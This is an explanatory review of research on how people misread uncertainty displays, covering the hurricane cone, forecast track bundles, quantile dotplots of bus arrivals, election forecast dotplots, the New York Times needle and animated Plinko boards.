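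Chart conventions can't explain the rain results, because people misread a plain percentage, even in Athens, where the mass media didn't report rain probabilities. The main alternative to Joslyn and Savelli's explanation is Gigerenzer and colleagues' view that people lack a group of cases to apply the percentage to. Adding the chance of no rain to the forecast reduced errors without naming any such group, which is some evidence for Joslyn and Savelli's explanation. But this was only one experiment, and people may well make the mistake for both reasons.

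When experts misread these displays, habit seems the more likely cause. Joslyn and Savelli describe a study by Wilson and colleagues (2019) in which a third of professional forecasters misread a map of the chance of more than a hundredth of an inch of rain, taking a stronger red to mean more rain instead of a higher chance of it. Gerst and colleagues (2020) showed temperature outlooks to people who work in emergency management, farming, water and energy. Grey areas marked a probability of near-normal temperatures, but almost half of these users thought they meant normal temperatures. People in these jobs deal with uncertain forecasts all the time, but they also see many maps on which colour shows an amount.

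Practice with a display may help even when instructions don't. In the follow-up with Nemec, participants made the error less often after their first attempt at using the bracket. The 36% error rate may therefore be too high for an overseer who uses the same display every day, and a better estimate for someone seeing it for the first time on a website.

All the bracket experiments come from Joslyn's group at the University of Washington, so an independent replication would be valuable. Other researchers have already accepted the finding, and *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* lists the deterministic construal error among the known misinterpretations of uncertainty charts.

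## The hurricane cone and the bundle of forecast tracks

When a hurricane approaches the United States, television stations and weather apps show a map with a cone that starts at the storm and widens along its expected route. The National Hurricane Center, which forecasts these storms for the government, introduced the cone in 2002. The cone is a prediction interval that marks where the centre of the storm will probably go. It poses a difficulty that the temperature bracket didn't, because most other shapes on a map, such as lakes and counties, show the physical size of something.

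### How the Center draws the cone

The hurricane specialist on shift first makes the forecast track by predicting where the storm's centre will be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. According to *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007), specialists look at several computer models, often start from an average of the ones that perform well, and adjust it in light of current conditions and their own experience. They also avoid large changes from one forecast to the next, because a track that swings back and forth would send officials contradictory signals.

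The width of the cone comes from the errors in past forecasts, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. For each forecast period, such as 48 hours, the Center takes its official forecasts from the past five years and measures how far each one was from the storm's actual position. It then draws a circle around the new storm's predicted position at 48 hours, with a radius just large enough to cover two-thirds of those errors. The cone is the area these circles sweep out along the track.

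The sizes of the 2026 circles are based on forecast errors from 2021 to 2025. The National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026) also lists the changes from the year before. The radii below are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, 2025 | Atlantic, 2026 | Eastern and central Pacific, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 | 39 | 37 |
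| 48 | 67 | 62 | 56 |
| 72 | 100 | 95 | 78 |
| 96 | 142 | 134 | 106 |
| 120 | 213 | 200 | 138 |

The cone for every Atlantic storm in 2026 is drawn from the same set of circles. Suppose the models agree that one storm will hit Florida in three days, while for another storm half of them predict Florida and half predict Texas. Both cones will be 190 nautical miles (about 350 km) wide at 72 hours. A cone's width therefore doesn't show whether the models agree about that storm. At five days, a Pacific storm's cone is about 30% narrower than an Atlantic storm's, whatever the models predict for either.

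The method resembles the archive search that found 70 failed motors among 100, except that the Center uses all its recent forecasts, whether the storms were easy or hard to predict, instead of looking for similar cases. Two cones in the same season can still look different, because a slow storm's circles overlap more and make its cone stubby. A viewer could easily mistake the difference in shape for a difference in confidence.

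Broad and colleagues call the idea that the Center tailors the cone to each storm "perhaps the more intuitive, but incorrect, interpretation". They didn't measure how many people believed it. In 2004 the Center's website didn't explain in any detail how it made the cone, so even a careful reader would have had trouble finding out.

The Center has changed the rule once since 2002. In 2007 it replaced the average error over ten years with the two-thirds rule. In 2026 it began issuing an experimental cone alongside the usual one. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026), this version replaces the circles with ellipses, which account for errors in the storm's speed separately from errors in its direction. The Center expects each ellipse to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. Henson's *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone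 of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* (2026) reports that speed errors tend to be larger, so the new cone is mostly longer and only a little wider.

The experimental cone's size is still based on forecast errors from the past five years. ABC13's *National Hurricane Center updates forecast products ahead of 2026 season* (2026) reports that the eventual goal is a more dynamic cone. If the Center one day sizes the cone for each storm, the intuitive interpretation that its width shows the uncertainty in that storm's forecast could become correct, even though people would still see the same kind of picture.

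### The line to Tampa

Broad and colleagues studied the 2004 season, when four hurricanes hit Florida in two months. They interviewed television meteorologists, read 101 articles from 14 Florida newspapers, examined a government survey about Hurricane Charley and analysed 962 public comments on the cone.

The cone for Hurricane Charley had a thin black line down the middle, marking the predicted track. The line ran to Tampa Bay from early on 12 August until late the next morning. At 2 pm on 13 August it moved about 100 miles south to Charlotte County, and less than two hours later the storm came ashore at Punta Gorda with winds of 145 mph. Many people in Charlotte County hadn't left, although the county had been inside the cone for four days and under a hurricane warning for about a day.

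In the government survey, 53% of people in the highest-risk zones around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% in similar zones on the southwest coast, which includes Charlotte County. About half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if Charley had seemed likely to hit their location directly. They seem to have taken the line for the storm's path, another case of the deterministic construal error. But they were explaining a decision that had turned out badly, and evacuation also depends on official orders, housing and transport. Broad and colleagues don't claim that the graphic caused people to stay.

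Several television stations removed the line, which is the obvious remedy. When the National Weather Service asked the public which graphic they preferred, 540 of the 962 respondents chose the original, 201 chose a row of coloured circles, and only 121 chose the same cone with dots but no line. One person complained of mentally joining the dots anyway. Some thought the alternatives showed a bigger cone, though all three were the same size. The respondents were volunteers who cared enough about hurricane maps to comment on them, so the general public may well be more confused.

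Some evidence also supports including the line. NOAA's *Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), a research review for the Center's parent agency, describes a simulation by Meyer and colleagues in which people followed an approaching hurricane from a virtual living room. Those who saw graphics with the line prepared more than those who saw only a cone, even if they lived far from the predicted path.

People also misread the cone's edges. Henson reports that nearly half of the more than 2,800 Floridians surveyed in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty” Graphic* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2022) thought the cone showed every path the storm might take. The cone is designed so that the storm's centre should fall outside any given circle a third of the time, and dangerous winds and flooding can extend far beyond the centre.

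A 2006 guide for boat owners, which Broad and colleagues quote, misread the cone in both ways. It said that the cone covered the area the whole storm was expected to reach, which is a referent misreading. It also said that the cone gave some idea of how the storm might change direction "using current data". Current data do go into the track, but the cone's width comes from forecast errors in earlier years. The second claim is the clearest mechanism misreading in the material Broad and colleagues collected, and it comes from one author who had not been asked about the method.

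### A wider cone and a bigger storm

Ruginski and colleagues (2016) tested how the display affects expectations of damage in an experiment with about 200 people. Participants rated the damage to an oil platform on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (severe), according to slides by Padilla, one of the researchers. They saw a cone with a centre line, a cone without one, a cone whose colour varied with the probability, a single track, or a bundle of possible tracks. Some platforms were 24 hours ahead of the storm and others 48 hours.

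Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) summarise the results in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. At the centre of the forecast, people who saw any of the cones expected more damage at the later time, while people who saw the bundle expected less. People who saw a cone were also more likely to say that the display showed the hurricane growing.

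The people who saw the bundle gave the better answer. The forecast is less certain at 48 hours than at 24, so a platform on the predicted track is less likely to be hit directly at 48 hours. Without any information about how the storm will change, expected damage should therefore be lower. But "damage" combines the chance of a hit with the size and strength of the storm, and the ratings don't show which of these factors people had in mind.

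Padilla and colleagues therefore asked about size and wind speed separately. They analysed answers from 179 University of Utah students, few of whom had ever experienced a hurricane. Each student saw either cones or bundles and answered questions about either size or wind speed. The instructions gave the storm's current size or wind speed, told students to assume that the storm would hit an oil rig, and asked what its size or wind speed would be on arrival. This made the chance of a hit irrelevant, and neither display indicated that the storm would change.

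For a rig at the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone chose a circle 0.69 steps larger than those who saw the bundle. Each circle on the scale was 30% larger than the one before, so the cone group imagined a storm roughly 20% wider. They also chose a wind gauge 0.85 steps higher. Afterwards, 70% of the students who had seen cones agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who had seen bundles.

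Real hurricanes often do grow, which may be why so many students who saw the bundle agreed. But this can't explain the difference between the groups, because everyone saw forecasts for the same two hurricanes and the displays were assigned at random.

The cone widens because forecasters are less certain about the path as time passes. Only 39% of students shown the cone agreed that forecasters' certainty fell in this way, compared with 53% of those shown the bundle. The students had received only a simple explanation of the display, and Padilla and colleagues think more information might have reduced the errors.

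Students expected weaker winds further from the centre of the forecast, and this effect was about twice as strong with the bundle, at roughly 0.4 gauge steps per 100 km. Distance should have made no difference, because they had been told to assume that the storm would hit. Those who saw the bundle probably took the thinning lines as a sign of a weaker storm, but fewer lines only meant that the storm was less likely to go there.

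### A track through the oil rig

In their second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students a bundle of tracks with two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which rig would suffer more damage. One rig was always closer to the centre of the forecast, where the tracks were densest, so it was the better answer. A track passed through the closer rig in half the trials and through the farther one in the other half.

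Students picked the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials (44%) when the track went through it, but in only 12 of 688 when the track went through the closer rig.

A third experiment, with 35 students, added the option of equal damage. In the 560 trials with a track through the farther rig, students chose the farther rig 238 times and equal damage 140 times. They chose the closer rig, which was the best answer, in the remaining 182 trials, or about a third of the time.

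The tracks are a sample of the routes the storm could take. Another sample from the same forecast would have lines in slightly different places, and the track that now crosses the farther rig might miss it. Routes have no natural order, so the display can't use fixed quantiles as the bus dotplot does. A hurricane is also far wider than a line, so a rig just beside a track would get much the same weather as one directly on it.

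*The Powerful Influence of Marks* (2020) found the same bias when people estimated the damage to a location. Changing the number of tracks reduced the bias somewhat, which suggests it depends partly on how much each line stands out.

These errors matter most to someone responsible for a single place. A mayor whose town lies between two lines may feel safer than the forecast warrants, while a state official looking at the whole coast has less reason to care where any one line falls. Padilla and colleagues recommend bundles for judgements about areas and patterns, but the advantage for areas is still a guess because they tested only single points.

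### What each line stands for

The Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia* explains that each line in a typical bundle is a different hurricane model's forecast. If the lines spread out, the models predict different paths for the storm. Other bundles could come from repeated runs of one model, like the runs used to produce a rain forecast.

Padilla and colleagues made their bundles in a third way. Their software generated both the cones and the bundles from the National Hurricane Center's forecasts for two past hurricanes, using the Center's published method for the cone. The spread of the lines therefore came from past forecast errors, as the width of the cone does. In many of the bundles on television, each line is a different model's prediction, but a student who thought this about the lines in the study would have been wrong.

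The difference would matter to an emergency manager who sees the lines move closer together overnight. If each line is a separate model's forecast, the forecasts have converged, which may be a reason to act. If the lines come from past errors, they will be closer together only because the storm is nearer and the forecast covers less time.

Padilla and colleagues asked about size, wind, damage and the forecasters' certainty, but not about where the cone or the tracks came from. Broad and colleagues studied what people took the graphic to show, but their sources included no question about how the Center had made it. It would be useful to ask people whether the cone would get narrower if every computer model agreed on the storm's route. The correct answer is no, and people who said yes would probably believe the cone measures disagreement between models.

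A map with hundreds of tracks is unreadable, so Liu and colleagues developed a way to show a smaller set that represents the whole bundle. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tested a related idea with forecasts of deaths from a disease. The researchers sorted up to 44 forecasts into eight groups by where they ended and showed one from each group.

People who saw the eight lines predicted the future trend better and were less surprised by the actual outcome, although people may place more trust in more heavily summarised charts. The two experiments had 695 and 389 participants. In the first, the researchers added the eight-line version seven weeks after the other conditions, so some of its advantage could come from differences between the groups.

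This method gives each group one line, whether the group contains a single outlying forecast or a large share of the total, so viewers can no longer judge probability by counting lines. Someone who sees two of the eight lines rising steeply might conclude that a quarter of the forecasts show a steep rise, when it could be only two of the 44. The method does keep unusual forecasts visible, which is valuable. The experiments measured how well people predicted the outcome, how surprised they were, how much they trusted the chart and how much effort it took, so they don't show whether anyone understood how the researchers had picked the lines.

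### Knowing what the cone means and using it

Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty (2018) studied how explaining the conventions of hurricane displays affects viewers. The title of their paper distinguishes "explicit" from "actionable" knowledge. A viewer who can state that the cone doesn't show the storm's size has explicit knowledge. That knowledge becomes actionable if the viewer also stops expecting a bigger storm where the cone is wider.

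Since 2011, the Center has included a statement on the map that the cone doesn't show the storm's size and that dangerous conditions can occur outside it. According to NOAA's review, an assessment after Hurricane Matthew in 2016 found that many members of the public and many of the weather service's partners still thought the cone showed the area the storm would affect. Some may never have read the statement, so this doesn't prove that they knew what the cone meant and failed to apply that knowledge.

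*The Powerful Influence of Marks* is better evidence because the researchers told some participants what the tracks represented. These instructions reduced the bias towards places with a track through them but didn't eliminate it. This average result could mean that everyone improved a little, or that some people learned the rule thoroughly while others ignored it. In either case, being able to explain what the lines mean is weak evidence that a person will judge the next map correctly. An agency that wants to know whether its emergency managers can use a bundle of tracks should also show them a map of two towns, with a track through the one less likely to be hit, and ask which to evacuate first.

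## Dotplots of bus arrivals and election results

The quantile dotplot has a better record than the hurricane cone or the temperature bracket. In two experiments on bus arrivals, the best dotplots helped people read probabilities more precisely and make better decisions. A team at Northwestern University then tried dots in forecasts of American elections, and almost everyone they interviewed mistook some of the marks for real things, most often votes.

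### Reading probabilities from dots

Kay and colleagues first surveyed 172 users of the transit app OneBusAway. These riders most wanted the app to add the probability that its displayed status was correct, because it sometimes listed a bus as departed before the bus had arrived. The researchers then compared four displays of the predicted arrival time: a smooth curve, a strip of 50 thin lines, and dotplots with 20 and 100 dots. The predictions came from a statistical model of about two weeks of real arrivals in Seattle.

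The online experiment had 541 participants, 90% of whom already used the app. Each person went through four scenarios, each with a different display that a short tutorial explained beforehand. In one scenario, a rider waiting for a bus wonders whether there is time to get coffee. Participants estimated the chance that the bus would come within 10 minutes and marked it on a slider from 0 to 100. A bubble on the slider converted the answer into dots, such as 4 out of 20 for 20%, so nobody had to do the arithmetic.

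People's estimates were, on average, only slightly too high with all four displays. The displays differed mainly in how much the estimates varied. When the true probability was 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with either the curve or 100 dots, and 16 with the thin lines. Kay and colleagues think estimates varied least with 20 dots because people can recognise the number of objects in a small group without counting them. In a 20-dot chart, the piles are rarely more than five dots high. With 100 dots, people may give up counting and judge the area, as they would with a curve.

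People were also more confident with 20 dots, averaging 81 out of 100, compared with 73 for the next best display. The 20-dot display was the only one with which more confident answers tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak. People found it much less attractive than the curve. Five respondents didn't want to see the uncertainty because they would then be responsible for a wrong decision, whereas now they can "just blame the app" if they miss the bus.

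### Deciding when to leave

People can read a probability correctly and still decide badly, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues paid participants according to how well they timed their trips (*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, 2018).

The analysis covered 408 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one of ten displays and decided 40 times when to be at the bus stop. In one scenario, a museum visitor earns 8 coins for each minute spent in the museum and 17 for each minute at home afterwards, but loses 17 for each minute of waiting at the stop. After each decision, the computer drew the bus's arrival time at random from the predicted distribution and showed the participant the result. Participants received their coins as a bonus of roughly $1 to $2.40.

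The researchers scored each decision by dividing what it would earn on average by what the best possible decision would earn on average. A choice worth 97 coins when the best was worth 100 scored 97%. Using averages removed luck from the score, so a rider who left far too late got no credit for happening to catch a delayed bus.

By the last trial, people who saw 50 dots scored about 97%, 5 points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent. A cumulative curve, which shows the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, worked almost as well. A curve has nothing to count, so people evidently don't need countable cases to decide well.

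The text displays were less reliable. Each gave one probability, such as an 85% chance that the bus would come at a certain time or later. With a 99% chance, people did about as well on average as with 20 dots, but less consistently. With 85%, they hardly did better than with no uncertainty shown. Fernandes and colleagues think a single probability suits some trade-offs between waiting and missing the bus but not others. In Joslyn and Savelli's temperature forecasts, by contrast, text was the only format that nearly everyone read correctly. So the format that people are least likely to misread may not lead to the best decisions.

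### What a correct count can hide

Neither bus study reports what people thought a dot was or how they thought the app made its predictions. Fernandes and colleagues ended their experiment with a survey of how well people understood the display, but they don't report the results.

Good scores don't show that riders know where the dots come from, because a rider can reach the right number through a false belief. Suppose a rider thinks that 20 dots show when the bus came on its last 20 trips. If three dots are before minute 8, this rider will put the chance of a bus that early at 15%, and so will a rider who knows that the dots are quantiles. Both will go to the stop at the same time and earn the same number of coins. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, because each arrival came from the distribution on the screen. A false belief about the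 source of the dots could therefore lead to a loss only if it changed how people read the probabilities.

Mistaking the dots for a record of the last 20 trips could mislead a rider at a real bus stop. The researchers fitted their model to the app's own predictions as well as to past arrivals, so the dots should move when the app learns of a delay, whereas a record of past trips would stay the same. On a day when roadworks slow every bus, a rider who believes the dots are such a record may ignore a forecast that already accounts for the delay.

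One such belief did appear in the pilot tests. OneBusAway labels a bus as early or late compared with its timetable, and some pilot participants treated the "late" label as a further sign of uncertainty. They were correcting for lateness that the model's predicted distribution already included. Fernandes and colleagues removed the label, and they revised the displays whenever participants thinking aloud revealed a common misunderstanding. This is good design practice, but it means the main experiment can't show how often people would misread a dotplot that hadn't been pilot-tested.

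### Thirteen people think aloud about an election

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Backstory to “Swaying the Public”*, describe how they designed forecasts for the 2022 elections of state governors. They built more than 40 prototypes, chose ten, and showed all ten to each of 13 people in video interviews totaling about 15 hours. All 13 had experience with election forecasting websites. Ten were Democrats or leaned Democratic, two were independents and one was a Republican.

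One prototype was a written summary. Three were still images: a single dotplot, a pair of dotplots with one party's dots upside down below the other's, and a grid of 100 small pie charts. The other six were animated. In most, dots or pie charts dropped into place until all 100 outcomes were visible, and in another, a needle swung between the two parties.

The forecasts gave the favourite a 74 in 100 chance of winning. The favourite was the Democrat in half the prototypes and the Republican in the other half. The paper describes the forecast vote share as a normal distribution with a mean of 52.5% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but that would make the chance of winning about 84%. The written summary gave the Democrat a 95% range of 45% to 59%, which implies a chance much closer to 74%, so the stated standard deviation is probably an error.

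Participants described each display, said how it made them feel about the race, and pointed out anything confusing. The core questions didn't ask what a dot stood for or how the model worked, so the researchers counted beliefs that came up as people talked. Other participants may have held the same beliefs without mentioning them.

*Swaying the Public*, an earlier paper on the project by Yang, Cai and colleagues, reports that 12 of the 13 mistakenly connected marks with real-world things. The table gives the counts for each kind of mistake. Some people gave more than one answer.

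| What people thought they saw | People | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A dot or sector is a vote | 7 | Referent |
| A dot or sector is a person | 3 | Referent |
| A dot or sector is a district | 1 | Referent |
| A dot or sector is a state | 1 | Referent |
| A dot or sector is a poll | 3 | Referent, and possibly mechanism |
| A dot or sector is a simulation | 1 | Nearly correct |
| An animation shows votes coming in | 6 | Referent |
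| An animation shows the model simulating live | 4 | Mechanism |

The researchers had given the single dotplot an on-screen label, "A dot shows the outcome of a simulation", and several other prototypes had similar labels. Nine people explained their understanding of a chart just after reading its notes, but four were sometimes confused by the notes.

### Why a dot looks like a vote

Somebody who watches red and blue dots pile up has good reason to think of a vote count. In an election, a dot could stand for a vote, a voter, a district or a poll, and people have seen marks stand for votes in the live dashboards that news outlets publish on election night. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one they designed for the 2024 election in *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*. A dot in a display about a single bus could stand for fewer things, though a past trip is an obvious one.

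A mistake about the dots also does more harm in an election forecast than in a bus forecast. A rider who mistakes the dots for past trips still gets the right probability, but a viewer who mistakes 74 blue dots for votes sees a landslide where the model predicts a fairly close race. The chance of winning and the share of the vote are both percentages, and they are easy to confuse. Five participants mistook the vote share for the chance of winning, five did the reverse, and five didn't understand how the two were related. One of them, a Californian, thought 74% sounded normal for a state that votes so heavily for the Democrats.

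Only one participant worked out the connection, with help from the written summary. They had assumed that 74% meant a result of 74 to 26, but realised that it meant something more like 55 to 45.

People's sense of whether they understood a chart was a poor guide to whether they did. Ten of the 13 participants found the single dotplot very clear, and it made all 13 feel more certain about who would win. The paired dotplots confused 12 of them. Each plot in the pair showed all 100 outcomes, so both had the same number of dots, and four people took this to mean that the race was exactly even.

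Yang and colleagues conclude that a chart can work well for bus arrivals and still cause unexpected misunderstandings when it shows election forecasts. They may be right, but the studies differ in more than their subject. Kay and colleagues gave people a tutorial and asked them for probabilities, while the election interviewers gave no tutorial and let people talk. If someone had interviewed 13 bus riders in the same way, some of them might have misunderstood the dots too.

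### Which of these beliefs are about the model

Most of the mistakes in the table are about what the marks stand for. Someone who takes a dot for a vote, a person or a state has misread the chart but may have no opinion about how the forecasters made their prediction. Similarly, the six who thought they were watching votes come in may not have realised that there was a prediction to explain.

The three who saw polls are harder to classify. They may also have thought that the model works by counting polls, but the published counts don't show whether any of them did.

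The clearest misunderstanding of how the model worked came from the four participants who thought it was simulating data as they watched. One said of an animation that "it was probably doing some of the different polls and simulations". The animations showed a forecast that the researchers had prepared beforehand. A technical fault, which the researchers later fixed, may have encouraged the mistake. It made the animations run slowly in ten participants' browsers, which could have looked like heavy computation.

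Some of the quoted remarks also hint at beliefs about the method that the researchers didn't count separately. One person judged the race by "the number of models" on one side of the line, as if each mark were one model in an ensemble. Another watched an animation in which dots dropped from one part of a chart to another and suggested that "maybe a bunch of Republicans just stay home". A third saw the same animation and took the disappearing dots to be people in a town who hadn't voted. The designers meant the animation to show how a spread of vote shares becomes a chance of winning, and nothing in it represented turnout.

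These remarks are some of the best evidence so far for Hullman's argument that viewers imagine a process behind a chart. Yang and colleagues noticed that people made up stories like these when they didn't understand the marks. If they are right, a clearer label might prevent some false beliefs about the model, even if it explains only what a dot represents.

The written summary caused a different problem. One sentence began "We have 95% confidence", and one participant thought this was how confident the forecasters felt and considered it rather low. The people in New York and Berlin who thought a chance of rain came from a vote among meteorologists also mistook a calculated number for human opinion, but here the wording strongly encouraged the mistake.

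These findings come from interviews with 13 people, all coded by one researcher. The sample is too small to estimate how common each belief is among voters. But these participants knew forecasting websites better than most people, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

### What the real model did

For the forecasts in the interviews, the researchers drew 100 vote shares at random from a bell curve instead of using a real election model. For the public website, they built a proper model, which *Swaying the Public* describes. The model used polls collected by FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site, to forecast the elections for governor in 33 states.

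The model treats each poll as a sample of voters. If N people in a poll support one of the two main parties, the number who support the Democrat follows a binomial distribution, as if each person had tossed a coin that lands on "Democrat" with probability q. The model then splits q into several parts:

logit(q) = support in that state on that day + pollster effect + method effect + population effect + state error + poll error

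The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which lets the model add the parts together while keeping q between 0 and 1. The pollster effect allows for companies whose results tend to favour one party. The method and population effects allow for similar tendencies that come from how a company conducted its poll and whom it asked.

The forecasters want to estimate the first part, the real support for the Democrat. The model assumes that this support drifts randomly from day to day until the election. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with an estimate based on previous elections and revises it using the polls. It can't make a forecast for a state that has no polls.

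Each run of the model produced 20,000 draws, each of which is one possible election result. A candidate's chance of winning is the share of draws in which they get more than half of the two-party vote. In the forecast for Georgia on 27 October 2022, the Republican Brian Kemp won in 73% of the draws. The dotplot condensed the 20,000 draws into 100 dots, 73 of which were on Kemp's side. The team's final forecasts favoured the eventual winner in every state except Nevada.

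Some of the participants' ideas about the model were partly right. The forecast does use polls, although the dots don't represent polls. "Simulation" is also a reasonable word for generating thousands of possible results at random. But the model doesn't simulate individual people voting, and the computer had finished the calculation before anyone opened the page.

Every dot depends on all the polls for the state, so if a news editor discovered that a polling company had invented its results, the forecasters would have to remove those polls and run the model again. In a state with only a few polls, all 100 dots could shift. An editor who thinks that each dot is a poll might instead cross out the dots they believe are that company's and count the rest.

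Each visit to the page shows the same stored forecast, and the number of dots won't change until the team updates the model. An editor who thinks the page runs a new simulation for each visitor might reload it several times, see 73 dots each time, and mistake the repeated result for confirmation of the forecast.

### "1 dot = 1 election outcome"

Yang and colleagues responded to the interviews mainly by adding explanations to the charts. They informally tried several ways to describe a dot and chose "1 • = 1 election outcome" as the most straightforward. They put this line at the top, where people would be less likely to miss it, and made the text and axes darker and thicker.

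The team also stated the chance of winning in words, with notes such as "out of 100 possible election outcomes, Kemp wins 73". They used another note to explain that the tallest pile of dots represents the 14 outcomes in which Kemp gets 51% to 52% of the vote. The notes present the chance of winning as a count of outcomes and the vote share as the result within an outcome. The team found that notes worked best as complete sentences, and placed each one next to the part of the chart it described.

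The team also changed some of the charts. In the paired dotplot, the two parties' dots shared a baseline, with half dots where the piles overlapped, so neither party's dots hung upside down. The team dropped the needle after Hullman and Anna Wiederkehr, a former FiveThirtyEight designer, said that even the improved version was too complicated. The final website had two kinds of dotplot, a pair of shaded intervals and an animated Plinko board.

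The team left out the written summary, although it had caused the least confusion in the interviews. It gave people a different idea of the election than any of the charts did, and the team wanted all visitors to receive similar information. That choice is defensible for an experiment with real voters, but the interviews give some reason to think the text gave people the more accurate idea.

The new label, "1 election outcome", directly addresses the misreading of what a dot represents, but it loses the hint that "the outcome of a simulation" gave about where the dot came from. The team added a line to the page with the Plinko board explaining that the model computes 20,000 equally likely outcomes, but they put the fuller explanation of their method further down the website's main page. From partial records of mouse movements, they estimate that more than 60% of participants may never have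 scrolled to it. A visitor could therefore understand the label and still think that the outcomes came from 100 experts or 100 past elections.

Yang and colleagues report that the notes helped with many of the earlier problems, though some ambiguity remained. Before the election, visitors to the website explained why they did or didn't trust the forecast. Of 1,059 responses, 72 mentioned complexity or ambiguity as a reason for distrust, and 51 mentioned a lack of explanation or openness about the method. Visitors were also asked whether anything confused them, but someone who was sure that a dot is a vote wouldn't have reported that mistake as confusion.

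The researchers also never compared the annotated charts with the same charts without notes. The interviews and the website differed in their participants, forecasts and questions, so the notes may not have caused all of the improvement. Even if they did, the team changed the wording, size and position of the labels together, so other designers can't be sure which changes to copy.

A follow-up study, *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024), used similar notes but didn't test them either. In three experiments, the researchers showed 498 people forecasts of invented presidential elections and measured how much they trusted each display. One of the displays this time was a written summary. In the last experiment, people could choose between the summary and a dotplot for their next forecast, and they chose the summary slightly more often. In a footnote, the researchers suggest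 a separate experiment on the effects of different notes.

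## An animated game board for election forecasts

The Plinko board on the 2022 election website ended up looking much like the dotplots, but viewers also saw how the dots got there. A ball dropped through a board of pegs, bounced left or right at each one and landed in a slot that stood for a share of the vote. Another 99 balls followed, and after about a minute they formed a dotplot. A statistical model of polls had finished calculating the forecast before the first ball fell, but to viewers the falling balls could seem to be producing it.

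Plinko is a game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Its board is a much older teaching device by the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. The 2022 team dates the device to 1889, but *A Cylindrical Galton Board at the Galton Board's 150th Anniversary* (2026) traces Galton's first mention of it to 1875.

### The needle that came first

On election night in 2016, the New York Times showed its live forecast as a quivering needle on a dial. Gregor explains in *Why we used jittery gauges in our live election forecast* (2016) that the team made the needle move to show that the forecast was live and updating continuously, and to show its uncertainty. The needle moved at random between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the simulated outcomes.

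These two aims conflict. If movement means that new data are arriving, a random twitch to the left looks like news. Quartz's *Those nerve-wracking New York Times dashboard fluctuations are not all real* reported that the forecast changed only once every 30 seconds and that most of the small movements were random. Quartz assumed that many readers had seen trends that didn't exist, but had no measurements. One reader discovered that the needle moved without new data when it kept moving on a ferry that had lost phone signal. The reader commented on Gregor's post that a note explaining the movement would have fixed the problem, and Gregor replied that the team had forgotten to add one. The Times turned the jitter off for its 2017 forecasts and let readers switch it off in 2018, according to FlowingData's *needle of uncertainty* (2018).

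Matthew Kay, one of the designers of the bus dotplots, liked the needle but thought it was the wrong object. People associate needles with measurement, so they took its rapid movement to mean the forecast was changing equally fast. In *Presidential Plinko*, Kay (2020) calls this a deterministic construal error. These viewers also had a false belief about the mechanism, since they thought new results were driving each movement. Kay wanted an object people already knew worked by chance, and chose Galton's board.

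Yang and colleagues later distinguished between figurative and mechanistic analogies. A figurative analogy borrows the appearance of a familiar object, such as a needle or a compass. A mechanistic analogy shows a familiar physical process that would generate about the same distribution as the forecast. Nothing about the way a needle works makes it more likely to point to 52% than to 58%, but the balls in a wooden copy of the Plinko board would pile up in roughly the shape of the forecast. Rolling dice is another mechanistic analogy. Yang and colleagues admit that the two kinds are not always easy to tell apart, and they weren't sure how to classify a bingo ball blower.

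### Kay's board starts from the answer

Electoral votes, which are allotted by state, decide US presidential elections. Kay's 2020 website showed FiveThirtyEight's and The Economist's forecasts of how many electoral votes Joe Biden would win, each on its own board. Visitors could drop one ball at a time to get a feel for the uncertainty, or drop them all.

Kay also released the method as a software package. By default, the code in *R/plinko_board.R* takes the dot positions of a quantile dotplot and rounds each to the nearest slot, so the final pile is determined before any ball falls. The code then generates a path for each ball to reach its slot.

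Each peg moves a ball half a slot to the left or right. If the board has 16 rows and a ball has to finish three slots to the right of centre, it needs six more moves to the right than to the left, so 11 go right and five go left. The program shuffles these moves into a random order, and the ball follows them down. If a slot is too far to reach in the available rows, the program makes the ball skip extra spaces, which a real ball couldn't do.

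If someone runs the animation again, the balls take different paths but form the same pile. On a wooden board, the pile would vary. With 100 balls and a 73% chance of each landing on one candidate's side, about two runs in three would put between 69 and 77 balls there. Kay's method keeps the fixed picture of a quantile dotplot, so the bounces don't affect the result.

### The 2022 board fits the pegs to the forecast

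For the 2022 website, Yang and colleagues looked for a board that would produce roughly the right forecast by itself. They treated the forecast as a bell curve and approximated it with a binomial distribution of the number of bounces to the right.

At each peg, a ball has an equal chance of moving half a slot either way. One such bounce has a variance of 1/4, measured in squared slots, and the variances of independent bounces add up. After n rows, the variance is n/4. If the forecast has a standard deviation of σ slots, the board therefore needs

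n = 4σ² rows.

The board needs 16 rows to produce a standard deviation of 2 slots, and 64 rows to produce one of 4 slots. In the forecast for Georgia, Brian Kemp had a 95% chance of getting between 46.3% and 57% of the vote, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. If each slot is one point wide, the board needs about 30 rows.

Each ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, so the pile is centred under the point where the balls drop. The last step is to move that point to the forecast's mean, about 51.7% for Kemp. The animation's captions explained that the balls start at the most likely outcome and that a taller board means a more uncertain election.

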